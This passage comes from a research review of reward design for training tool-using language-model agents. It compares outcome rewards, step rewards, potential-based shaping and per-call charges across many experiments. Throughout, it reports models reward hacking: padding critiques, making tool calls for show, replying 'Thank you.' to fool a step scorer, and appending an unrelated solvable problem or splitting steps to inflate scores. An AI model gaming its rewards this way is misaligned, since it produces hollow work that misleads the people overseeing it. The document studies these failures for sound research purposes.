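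The harm was greatest where the model needed tools least. On one counting test, turns rose from 1.22 to 2.35 and accuracy fell from 89.0 to 83.1 percent. On two of the three visual search tests, where a closer look can help, accuracy rose by more than a point. The average accuracy loss of 1.2 points could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 59 percent increase in turns.

Song and colleagues' own reward, however, beat outcome-only training in this comparison, reaching 68.1 percent. It encourages tool use on questions that most runs get wrong and discourages it on questions that most runs get right. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against a crude bonus but weak evidence against rewarding tool use at all.

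Rewards for written reasoning can go wrong in the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. They rewarded the right choice and added a bonus for resembling a human's critique. At first the bonus depended on how many of the human's points the model covered, with no deduction for extra points. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results.

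Wang and colleagues switched to a measure that also counts irrelevant points against the model. After long training, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and its bonus kept rising while its choices got worse. The researchers then told the AI judge to check for repetition before scoring.

Sinha and colleagues trained small models to read charts and wanted them to write out their reasoning, so they gave a full length reward to responses of between 150 and 400 tokens. Some models padded their responses with blank lines or repeated the same step several times. This usually happened early in training and could cause a collapse from which the model never recovered. The researchers added a half reward at 100 tokens so that the model could lengthen its responses gradually, and gave no reward to responses with more than five line breaks in a row.

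A supporter of outcome rewards would point out that each fix came after a model had found a loophole, and closed only that one. Models might still rephrase a critique instead of repeating it word for word, or add filler sentences instead of blank lines. But both teams kept their extra rewards and got better models than they did without them, so the loopholes did not outweigh the benefits.

*Proof-of-Use* also found empty activity in its comparison model, a research agent rewarded for format and the final answer but not for individual tool calls. After training with a larger set of tools, the agent made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 percent to the browser that would have let it read the pages it found. When the researchers replaced the results of a tool call with the single word "content", the agent carried on as though it had found the information it wanted. They give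 one example and say they saw the pattern consistently.

*Proof-of-Use* attributes tool calls made for show to the dominance of the outcome reward, which is evidence against rewarding outcomes only. A defender could reply that the format reward encouraged these calls because it covered the form of the tool calls. That is possible, but almost every outcome-only system has a format reward, so if the defender is right, such systems can still produce calls made for show.

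The alternative in *Proof-of-Use* rewards an agent for citing what it found and for giving answers that the citations support. On one set of questions that require several facts, an AI judge marked 78.0 percent of this agent's answers correct, against 67.4 percent for the comparison agent. But the new agent was first trained on worked examples written by GPT-5, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

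The evidence that rewarded activity becomes empty is suggestive but thin. Only two of these five works, *CodeDance* and *DeepEyesV2*, trained the same model with and without a reward for tool use, and *DeepEyesV2* describes the model's behaviour in that trial but does not report its accuracy. The critique and chart results are anecdotes from training, with no figures for how often the padding occurred. *Proof-of-Use* includes a comparison, but it tests a different reward. A third controlled result comes from the experiment by Dariani and colleagues, in which a small model made 18 calls where about three would do. These results do not establish how common the problem is, but the arithmetic gives a reason to expect it wherever the model loses little by taking an empty action.

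### Models that stop using their tools

The result hardest to reconcile with the outcome-only view comes from *DeepEyes* itself. Zheng and colleagues trained versions of their model with different rewards and tested them on three benchmarks that require finding small details in large images.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
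| Outcome and format only | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Bonus for zooming in, right or wrong | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Bonus for zooming in on correct runs | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| Reasoning in text, no zoom tool | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming in and finished 15 points below where it had started on HR-Bench 4K. The bonus on correct runs gave the best results of the three rewards, and the model didn't degenerate into making dummy calls. It used the zoom tool more for a while and then more selectively, even though the bonus never penalised extra calls.

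In the last row of the table, a model trained on the same data without a zoom tool scored 75.4 on HR-Bench 4K, slightly better than the winner. Something other than giving up the tool must therefore have caused the outcome-only run's fall to 53.4. The tool does seem to matter on the larger images of HR-Bench 8K, where the model without it trailed the winner by 12 points.

Song and colleagues' comparison also suggests that the collapse is avoidable. Their outcome-only model scored 74.5 and 71.1 on the same two benchmarks, although it rarely took more than one turn. The training data differed, and so did the starting point, because their model had first been trained on worked examples.

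The starting point matters, plausibly because an outcome reward strengthens tool use only if runs with tools turn out better than runs without them. If a model starts out writing code that often fails, its early runs with code do worse, and training discourages code before the model has learned to write it properly. Hong and colleagues saw this in their first trial and concluded that the model needed a "cold start", a period of imitating worked examples before reinforcement learning.

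For those examples, they collected solutions from stronger models and kept only the ones with correct answers and error-free code. They then trained the model with rewards for outcome and format alone, using questions that the starting model usually failed but could solve with tools. The finished model still used tools and chose them to suit the task, cropping images for questions about visual details and calculating for questions about numbers. It scored 63.7 percent on a test that requires searching the web, compared with 53.8 percent for an earlier model built for searching. This is the best practical argument for outcome-only rewards, because it shows that a developer can teach tool use by example and select tasks that need it, without rewarding tool calls.

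Others use a bonus and then withdraw it. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards tool use in a first stage of training and only correct answers in a second. That seems a reasonable compromise, since any padding learned in the first stage is no longer rewarded in the second. But an outcome reward doesn't penalise padding, so some could survive.

*FaithEyes* (2026), by contrast, objects to tying the tool reward to a correct answer. On a question too hard for the model, a careful call and a broken one both earn nothing, so the reward doesn't encourage working code. *FaithEyes* instead bases the reward on the proportion of calls that help, whatever the final answer. When it compared the two designs, the tied reward led to more failed calls and a collapse in tool use. Making more calls doesn't in itself raise a proportion as it does a count, so this design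 avoids the arithmetic problem above as long as the judge of helpfulness is reliable.

### Sparse feedback

This difficulty grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent will succeed in only about 0.6 percent of its runs. In a group of eight runs, all will fail about 95 percent of the time. When they do, their scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from eight expensive runs.

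Developers can reduce the waste by choosing tasks of the right difficulty. Zheng and colleagues discarded questions that a standard model always or never answered correctly. This works when plenty of questions remain, but a developer who wants an agent to do something no current model can do may have none.

Even when a run succeeds, outcome rewards don't show which actions helped. Standard GRPO gives the same advantage to everything the model wrote in a run, including both decisive and pointless searches. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) points out that runs with the same answer can contain useful, redundant or irrelevant calls, and that a run can gather good evidence and still end in a wrong answer. Training on outcomes alone gives no credit for the good work in such a run. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) attributes brittle behaviour, including abnormal rates of tool use,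 to sparse outcome rewards.

Over many runs, a search that helps should appear more often in the successful ones than in the failed ones, so training will favour it. But a needless call that does no harm will appear about equally often in both, so an outcome reward has little effect on it. Rewarding only outcomes therefore removes the incentive to churn, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid needless calls.

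### Dependence on the verifier

An outcome reward is only as good as its verifier, which is the test, program or judge that decides whether the agent succeeded. Even a correct verdict can mislead, most simply when the agent guessed right. Wang and colleagues found that models very rarely reached the right answer to maths problems through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers. But when the task is to choose the better of two responses, a guess is right half the time. On that task, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26 percent of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34 percent, yet an outcome reward would give those critiques full credit.

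The neglected part of the work also suffered, much as Holmström and Milgrom would have predicted. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for making the right choice, its critiques relied on generic praise such as "clear" and "comprehensive". The critiques contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 in those from a model that was also rewarded for resembling human critics.

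The model with the bonus also chose better on all seven benchmarks. Its scores average 63.4 percent, against 61.6 for outcome-only training. The paper reports the higher average as 64.8, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists. A gain of less than two points is modest for a reward that needed human critiques and repeated fixes to prevent padding. But someone who uses a critic usually wants to read the critique, and the outcome reward didn't help with the critique itself.

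Rewarding only outcomes is safest for tasks like maths problems or well-tested programs, where a wrong method seldom produces a result that passes. It is riskier for research reports or financial advice, where a verifier may accept a plausible conclusion that the agent never properly supported.

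## The case for rewarding steps, with rules against padding

Supporters of step rewards think that training on outcomes alone wastes too much information, and that long tasks need feedback along the way. They accept that step rewards have often led to padding, but they blame the way developers add up the rewards. If they are right, a better way of adding them up and a few rules would let an agent learn from its steps without getting extra reward for needless ones.

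### Credit assignment and process reward models

Researchers call this problem credit assignment, which means working out how much each decision in a run contributed to the result. Suppose an agent finds a company's accounts, opens the right page, misreads a figure and reports it. An outcome reward discourages all four actions equally. A process reward model, which scores each intermediate step, could give the first two high scores and the third a low one.

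A process reward model needs labels to learn which steps are good. The best-known set of human labels covers 800,000 steps but only 12,000 maths problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). The researchers replaced human labels with majority votes, having an AI model check each solution 16 times to decide whether each step was correct. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the votes. Their labels matched the majority vote on 89 percent of those steps, while they matched a single check on 76 percent.

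Process reward models are good at choosing between finished solutions. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested its model on maths problems with 1,024 attempted answers each. A single attempt was right 42.4 percent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 percent, and the answer the model ranked highest 62.6 percent.

Training with the same scores is harder because the model that writes the solutions changes in response to them. DeepSeek's researchers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts in developing the reasoning model R1.

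### The bicycle that rode in circles

Padding of this kind is older than language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because the program earned a reward for the part of each circle that led toward the goal without being penalized for the rest.

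*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture (Klassen, 2016), gives a smaller example with the same fault. A rider starts at the first of four places on a path, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between places loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the developer adds 3 points for every forward move. Going forward now earns 2 points and going back loses 1, so the rider gains 1 point on every round trip and has no reason to finish.

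Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a bonus without this fault. The developer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, which estimates how promising the state is. (A state is the whole situation the agent is in, such as the rider's place on the path.) When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the agent gains reward equal to any rise in potential and loses reward equal to any fall.

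In Klassen's example, the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A forward move between places still earns a reward of 2, but a backward move now earns −4.

| Route | No bonus | 3 per forward move | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten round trips, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

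The potential-based bonus adds 9 to every route, so the direct route stays the best. A round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

This works for any run and any potential. If a run passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to sₙ, its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel, as in any telescoping sum. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the run began. The bonus therefore changes the total reward by the same amount however the agent acts from that start, so whichever way of acting was best without the bonus is still best with it.

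The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state and to be zero wherever a run can end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. If Klassen's rider could give up at the fourth place and keep its potential of 9, it would earn a bonus for getting close and quitting. The goal's own potential of 9 does no harm when the goal is the only ending, because subtracting 9 from every potential makes the goal's potential zero without changing any bonus. Without discounting, every way of acting must also reach an end eventually.

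*Length Value Model* (2026) states that the task reward and the bonus must use the same discount factor, and that the potential should not change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that the potential may change over time. These claims are compatible because the terms still cancel if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount added when it entered. They no longer cancel if a developer recalculates the potential between those two moments.

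Ng and colleagues also showed that, without knowing more about the task, a developer cannot get this guarantee from any other form of bonus. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several standard learning methods, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting with better guesses about the value of each action. The bonus therefore guides the agent's search without changing its goal.

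An agent therefore can't earn extra reward by repeating a search or by undoing and redoing its work. But the bonus doesn't discourage needless actions that do no harm. Klassen's rider avoids round trips only because the original reward already subtracted 1 for each move. If the original reward depends only on the final answer, an extra search that changes nothing doesn't lower the agent's reward.

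### Scoring a run by its worst step

Process reward models for language models usually rate each step on its own rather than by differences in potential. Standard reinforcement learning then credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng and colleagues blame this summation for most of the reward hacking.

The effect is visible in one nine-step solution to a geometry problem. The first three steps set up the problem and scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six tried to solve it, and four of them contained errors and had negative scores. Adding each step's score to the scores of all later steps gave the first three steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The fourth step scored 0.90, but its credit was −0.17 because of the errors after it, and every later step also had negative credit. Training on this solution would therefore encourage setting up problems and discourage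 trying to solve them.

Models trained this way stopped solving problems. In one example, the model answered a trigonometry question with seven titled steps about which identities one might use, but never calculated anything. Each step looked sensible on its own, as a churning broker's individual trades can, but none produced the answer.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score. The worst step and every step before it receive that score as credit, since they led to the mistake, and later steps receive zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that gives low scores much more weight than high ones.

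If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the sum is 2.6 and the minimum is 0.8. Adding ten more steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum to 11.6 but leaves the minimum at 0.8. An added step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model rewarded on the minimum gains nothing by padding.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, with each kind of reward.

| Training reward | Average on five maths tests |
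|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | about 30% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, worst step counts | 49.3% |
| Worst step, plus verified answers on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the model performed well below its starting level. Verified answers did not prevent the collapse. When the model was trained with worst-step scoring instead, it matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about 30 percent of the updates.

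The combined reward probably does help, but by less than the 53.3 percent figure suggests. Almost all of the gain comes from one test, AMC23, where the combined reward scored 82.5 percent and both alternatives scored 60.0. On the other four tests, the three trained models average within a point of one another. The combined reward also came first with two other starting models, by two to three points.

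Worst-step scoring also delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In training without verified answers, the step scores suddenly rose at around update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. The process reward model evaluates text from left to right and cannot detect that no solution will follow, so it identified no errors in these replies. The 49.3 percent comes from the best version saved during training. A developer without any verified answers would have trouble knowing when to stop training.

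Adding verified answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, but the balance between the two rewards still mattered. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with another model, training went normally for about 360 updates and then collapsed within five. The cause was a batch of long, highly repetitive solutions that the verifier accepted because they ended in the right answer. A rule against padding, which treated very repetitive solutions as wrong, barely helped because the model began repeating itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector did not catch.

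### Paying for the share of correct steps

Rewarding the proportion of steps that are correct also stops the reward from growing with the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues tested this reward and three others, using the process reward model they had trained on votes. The model explains each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then judges the whole solution.

| Reward | How it works | How models exploited it |
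|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 if the scorer judges the solution correct, otherwise 0 | Adding a different, easier problem |
| Verdict and share | 60% verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Splitting steps |
| Selective credit | As for the verdict, but ignoring correct steps in failed solutions and incorrect steps in successful ones | Adding steps |
| Blended credit | 80% verdict, 20% step scores divided by the number of steps | Putting everything in one step |

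The share of correct steps can't exceed 100 percent, but a model can still raise it without fixing any errors. With one error in four steps, the share is 0.75. If the model splits the three correct steps into eleven, 11 of 12 steps are correct, and the share rises to 0.92. Since the share counts for 40 percent of the reward, the failed solution earns about 0.37 instead of 0.30. If every solution in a group has failed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn this small gain into a large push toward longer solutions.

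Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation. The average number of steps rose steadily during training, along with the reward. In their example, the model solved the same problem in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 after 270, with the same correct answer. The later solution took nine steps to understand the notation and convert two numbers, which the earlier one had done in two. Splitting a fully correct solution into more steps does not increase its reward, so the habit had spread beyond the cases where it did. Verdict and share was the least accurate of the four rewards.

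Selective credit produced even more inflation when the researchers trained without a penalty on the number of steps. It doesn't directly reward extra steps, but the scorer missed most of the errors in very long solutions, so padding helped the model by making its errors harder to catch. A supervisor reading a long agent log could miss errors in the same way.

Blended credit caused the opposite problem. If one fully correct solution has a single step worth 1 and another has five steps worth 0.2 each, both add up to 1. But the method compares each step with the average of all six, which is 0.33, so the single step is far above average and the other five are below it. After division by the standard deviation, the one-step solution has a credit of +2.24 and the first step of the other has −2.24. Models responded by putting the entire solution inside one pair of step markers. Cheng and colleagues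 had seen the same thing after a poor choice of average. Their software recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines.

Both kinds of model used fewer steps without becoming more efficient. Their one-step solutions contained as much text as before, or far more in Cheng and colleagues' case. A developer who divides a reward by the number of tool calls should expect something similar, such as an agent that packs twenty searches into one script.

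The plain verdict gave the best published result across six maths tests, averaging 47.4 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for training on known correct answers and 34.5 percent for the starting model. Some of these tests have only 30 questions, but the advantage was still nearly four points when the researchers averaged 16 attempts per question. On the three tests where they compared all four rewards, selective credit did best at 44.0 percent, and the verdict scored 41.1 percent.

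The verdict needed its own rule against padding. Without strict rules on format, the model attempted the problem it was given, then added an unrelated one it could solve. In one case it answered a question about walking speeds incorrectly, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ below that answer and received full marks. Within 100 updates, models earned nearly perfect rewards while their test accuracy fell to almost zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by allowing only one answer and no text after it.

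The success of the verdict supports checking steps more than rewarding them. A scorer that judged only the final answer led to 33.5 percent on the same three tests, compared with 41.1 percent for the one that first explained its judgment of every step. But the reward was a single number for the whole solution, so a defender of outcome rewards could reasonably call it an outcome reward with a careful verifier.

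### Step rewards for agents that use tools

All of these experiments used mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong. A tool call is harder to score because an agent can run a search correctly and get accurate results even when it had no reason to search. Rewarding each milestone once, instead of rewarding every step, keeps the rewards from piling up, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that milestone rewards can still change which runs score best.

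*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system that learns from a language model's feedback should use potential-based bonuses or justify not doing so. The potential is difficult to find. Distance is a natural choice for a bicycle, but nobody has a formula for how close a half-finished software repair is to working. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, considers the exact method rarely practical in such settings and gives up the guarantee to get more feedback.

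As a substitute, *TACO* (2026) asks the model for its answer just before and just after a tool call, and scores the call by the change in correctness. A call scores 1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, -1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. This comes close to the definition of a needless action, because it compares the result with and without the call. However, it can undervalue calls that only prepare for later ones. In the chemistry run described earlier, the model could not answer until its second lookup, so the first lookup would score 0 even though it was necessary. *TACO* also presents the theorem as support for the form of its reward, not as a guarantee for the whole system, because its training compares groups of runs and the trial answers only approximate the value of a state.

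*Tev* (2026) still rewards changes in potential but deliberately drops the rule that the potential must be zero at the end of every run. The potential is 1 only when the verifier accepts the work, so a successful run always scores higher than a failed one, and failed runs score higher the further they got. If all eight runs in a group fail, the model can still learn from the better failures. Because the intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are added up, an agent earns nothing overall by breaking something and repairing it.

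*Lean4AgenticRL* has the most extensive rules against padding. The agent first plans its work in stages, such as finding a bug, repairing it and testing the repair. Each stage has a goal, which a program checks where possible and an AI judge checks otherwise. Other programs check the tool calls for known kinds of padding, including immediate repetition and commands that do nothing. Individual calls never earn reward, though they can lose it by matching one of these patterns.

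| Step | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Stage goal met | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Stage goal not met | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Stage goal met, but the step breaks a padding rule | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty for a padded step is 2.5 in an otherwise good run but only 0.2 in a failed one. Training averages over the steps in each stage, so taking more steps doesn't give a stage more weight. The system uses stage rewards only when all runs in a group fail or at least three quarters succeed, which is when outcomes alone give the weakest guidance. For other groups it uses the outcome reward.

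The larger of the two models trained this way completed 77.3 percent of the tasks in TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line work. Across three benchmarks, the two models beat their starting models by 9.89 percent on average. These results are strong evidence that a serious coding agent can be trained with step rewards, but weaker evidence for the padding rules, because the gain also reflects the planning system and the rest of the training. Such rules also catch only the kinds of padding someone has listed. For example, a ban on immediate repetition would not by itself stop an agent from alternating between two pointless commands.

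Training can also use step scores without rewarding the agent for them. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses them only to decide which partly finished runs get more attempts, and then trains on outcomes. An agent gains no reward from high step scores, though it may still influence which of its runs are continued.

### Steps that only look useful

A better reward formula can avoid rewarding an agent twice for the same progress, but someone still has to judge whether the agent made any progress. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded small models for each sentence of reasoning that agreed with a source text, and the models wrote accurate sentences that added nothing. The researchers then penalized sentences that added too little to the most similar earlier one. This should catch restatements, but a new but irrelevant fact from the same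 text would pass.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, explain why such gaps are hard to close. They call a substitute reward hackable if some change in behaviour would raise it while lowering the true reward. They prove that if an agent may act in any way, including at random, a substitute is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives all behaviour the same score. Potential-based bonuses that meet Ng and colleagues' conditions pass this test because they don't change the ranking, but a score for steps that look useful fails it.

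The test is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a reward fails if a harmful change exists, whether or not training will find it. Worst-step scoring fails the test, yet it improved Cheng and colleagues' model for well over 200 updates before the model found the loophole. An imperfect step reward can therefore be worth using for a while, if the developer has an independent way to notice when it stops working.

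In practice, rules against padding rely on checking outcomes. Verified answers kept Cheng and colleagues' model from gaming its rewards, *TACO* requires the right answer to measure whether a call helped, and *Tev* ties its potential to a verifier. Step rewards can make learning from a verifier faster and less wasteful. On tasks with no reliable verifier, an agent trained on step rewards can learn to score well without doing the task well, because nobody is checking the scorer.

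## The case for charging the agent for each action

Neither outcome rewards nor potential-based step rewards give an agent a reason to skip a harmless call. Supporters of a charge would deduct from the agent's score for every action, so that it acts only when the action is worth more than the deduction. This is the opposite of a vendor's fee per action, which the agent collects. In the earlier research example, an agent that kept the full value of its work and was charged 2 per action would stop after three actions, as the client would want.

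### When a call is worth its price

Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the developer deducts α for each call. If the agent would succeed with probability p without a further call and q with it, making the call changes its expected score by

(q − α) − p = (q − p) − α

The call therefore pays only if it raises the chance of success by more than α.

| Effect of the call on success | Net gain if α = 0.05 | Net gain if α = 0.5 |
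|---|---|---|
| From 0.60 to 0.90 | +0.25, so call | −0.20, so skip |
| From 0.97 to 0.98 | −0.04, so skip | −0.49, so skip |

At the lower charge, the agent makes the valuable call and skips the nearly worthless one. At the higher charge, it skips both and gives up 30 points of success. That may be the right choice, because α is the price of a call relative to the value of success. If success is worth $10 to the client and a call costs 50 cents, α should be 0.05. If the call costs $5, α should be 0.5, and the client would rather not buy it.

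*ToolGate* (2026) traces this reasoning to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) breaks the decision into whether the model needs help, whether the call would provide it, and whether the gain justifies the cost. Estimating q − p is hard because, as *ToolGate* points out, a single run shows what happened with a call or without it, but not both. Most of the methods below get around this by comparing several runs on the same question.

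The rule also has to cover plans with several actions. In the chemistry run, the agent has to weigh the joint gain from the two lookups against their total charge, 2α.

If a wrong answer loses η points, success is worth 1 + η more than failure, and the threshold falls to α/(1 + η). With η = 1 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, so the call that lifts success from 0.60 to 0.90 becomes worthwhile. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) derives the matching condition under which every tool scores worse than answering directly.

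Telling an agent the price of each action may be enough to change its behavior. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.154 higher on 200 questions, after call charges were subtracted, when it was told that each call had a price of 0.05. The comparison runs lacked some fixes for formatting errors, but those errors and cut-off replies affected only about 5 percent of those runs, so they probably explain only part of the gain. Most research on charges builds them into training instead.

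### Favouring the correct run with the fewest calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced a method called OTC, short for optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization. For each question, OTC records n, the fewest calls in any correct run so far. A correct run with m calls then scores

sin(πm ÷ (m + n)) if n is above zero, or cos(πm ÷ (2m + c)) if n is zero

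The constant c controls how fast the reward falls. The researchers set it to the maximum number of calls, which was four in their search experiments. That gives these rewards:

| Calls in a correct run | Fewest is 0 | Fewest is 1 | Fewest is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

OTC multiplies the reward for making fewer calls by the reward for correctness, so a wrong answer scores zero however few calls the model made. When the researchers added the two rewards instead, the model raised its score by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

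The formula above is for GRPO. The version for PPO, an older training method that doesn't compare groups of runs, always uses the cosine. With it, a first call raises the expected reward if it multiplies the chance of success by more than about 1.15. A call that lifts success from 0.60 to 0.90 easily meets that threshold, but one that lifts it from 0.97 to 0.98 doesn't. A call that lifts success from 0.02 to 0.04 also meets it, although a flat charge of 0.05 would rule that call out. On questions the model usually fails, OTC therefore rewards calls with smaller gains than a flat charge would.

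The researchers compared OTC with Search-R1, which rewards only correct answers. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained with OTC's PPO version made 1.04 searches per question instead of 3.28, and its accuracy was 44.6 percent instead of 44.9. The smaller 3B model lost nearly five points of accuracy with the PPO version but gained four with the GRPO version. On two sets of competition maths problems, where the tool was code, the 7B model made less than 40 percent as many calls. It kept its accuracy on one set and lost 3.3 points on the other, or one question out of 30.

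In the search experiments, Wang, Qian and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to make every search count, so the charge may not explain the whole drop in calls. They did not change the prompt in the maths experiments, and calls still fell by 41 to 67 percent.

They also proposed a measure called tool productivity:

Tool productivity = correct answers ÷ total tool calls

The 7B model's productivity score rose from 0.136 to 0.429. This score should be read alongside accuracy, much as turnover should be read alongside the cost ratio. The 3B model's score rose 51 percent even though its accuracy fell by nearly five points, and a model that never called a tool could get an infinite score by answering one question correctly. The abstract of the later conference version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, makes a more qualified claim, describing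 accuracy as comparable "especially for the larger models".

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

OTC can't detect a needless call that every correct run makes. If all 16 runs on a simple sum use a calculator, the minimum will be one call, and the data won't show that the model could have solved the sum without it. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, found that models trained with tools produce very few runs without them. Their method, EAPO, forbids tools in at least two of the 16 runs on every question.

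EAPO then compares each run's calls, c, with the fewest in any correct run, c_min, and calculates an efficiency score:

e = exp(−β(c − c_min))

With β = 1, the setting in the main experiments, each extra call cuts e by about 63 percent. The method also measures the question's difficulty, d, as the share of runs that failed. A correct run receives

d + (1 − d) × e

Suppose a correct run makes two more calls than the minimum, so e is 0.14. If 14 of the 16 runs succeeded, d is 0.125 and the reward is 0.24. If only two succeeded, d is 0.875 and the reward is 0.89. The two extra calls therefore reduce the reward by 76 percent on the easy question and 11 percent on the hard one. *AdaTIR* (2026) similarly applies its penalty only to correct runs and adjusts it for difficulty. It also limits the penalty so that it can't make a correct run's advantage negative.

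As a side effect of EAPO's formula, needless calls reduce the penalty for a badly formatted run. Such a run scores −1, and multiplying that by a fraction makes it less negative. This probably matters little once a model has learned the format.

Across nine benchmarks and three models, EAPO scored 7 to 10 percent higher than standard GRPO, in relative terms, with 18 to 25 percent fewer calls. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, calls fell only on factual questions, from 2.87 to 2.08. On maths they rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. On a set of grade-school problems, the trained model still made 1.01 calls per question, though the untrained model solved 90.2 percent of them without tools. EAPO seems to have reduced repeated searching but not the use of code for easy sums. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need questions ranging from easy to hard.

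Removing the charge while keeping the rest of the method raised calls on one factual benchmark from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the score from 54.1 to 51.2. Removing a different component, which adjusts how much the model learns from each word based on how sure it was of that word, lowered the score almost as much. So the charge explains the drop in calls better than it explains the gain in accuracy.

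### Keeping the charge apart from accuracy

A developer who subtracts a charge from the accuracy reward has to choose its size, and *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no size works well. The table illustrates the problem with four runs on one question, showing each run's advantage under a small charge, a large charge, and the paper's own method, HDPO.

| Run | 0.01 per call | 0.3 per call | HDPO |
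|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 call | +1.04 | +1.41 | +1.15 |
| Correct, 5 calls | +0.96 | −0.13 | +0.85 |
| Wrong, 1 call | −0.96 | +0.13 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, 5 calls | −1.04 | −1.41 | −1.00 |

The small charge hardly separates the two correct runs, because the difference between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation. The large charge separates them but makes a wrong answer with one call score higher than a right answer with five.

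HDPO calculates two advantages and combines them only at the end. The first compares all runs on accuracy. For the second, each correct run with T calls scores 1/(T + 1) and is compared only with the other correct runs, provided there are at least two. A wrong run therefore can't gain by making fewer calls, and the charge has no effect until the model starts getting a question right. In training, the accuracy advantage had a weight of 1 and the second advantage had a weight of 0.15.

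The argument that small charges have too little effect holds only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every run is correct, even a tiny charge has a strong effect, as a tiny bonus does. HDPO avoids the weak effect in mixed groups but keeps the strong effect of tiny charges, since it also divides by the standard deviation among correct runs.

Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can run code or search the web. They report that it used tools 2 percent of the time, against 98 percent with standard GRPO, and was more accurate. Averaging the five benchmarks on which they varied the weight gives:

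| Weight on efficiency | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
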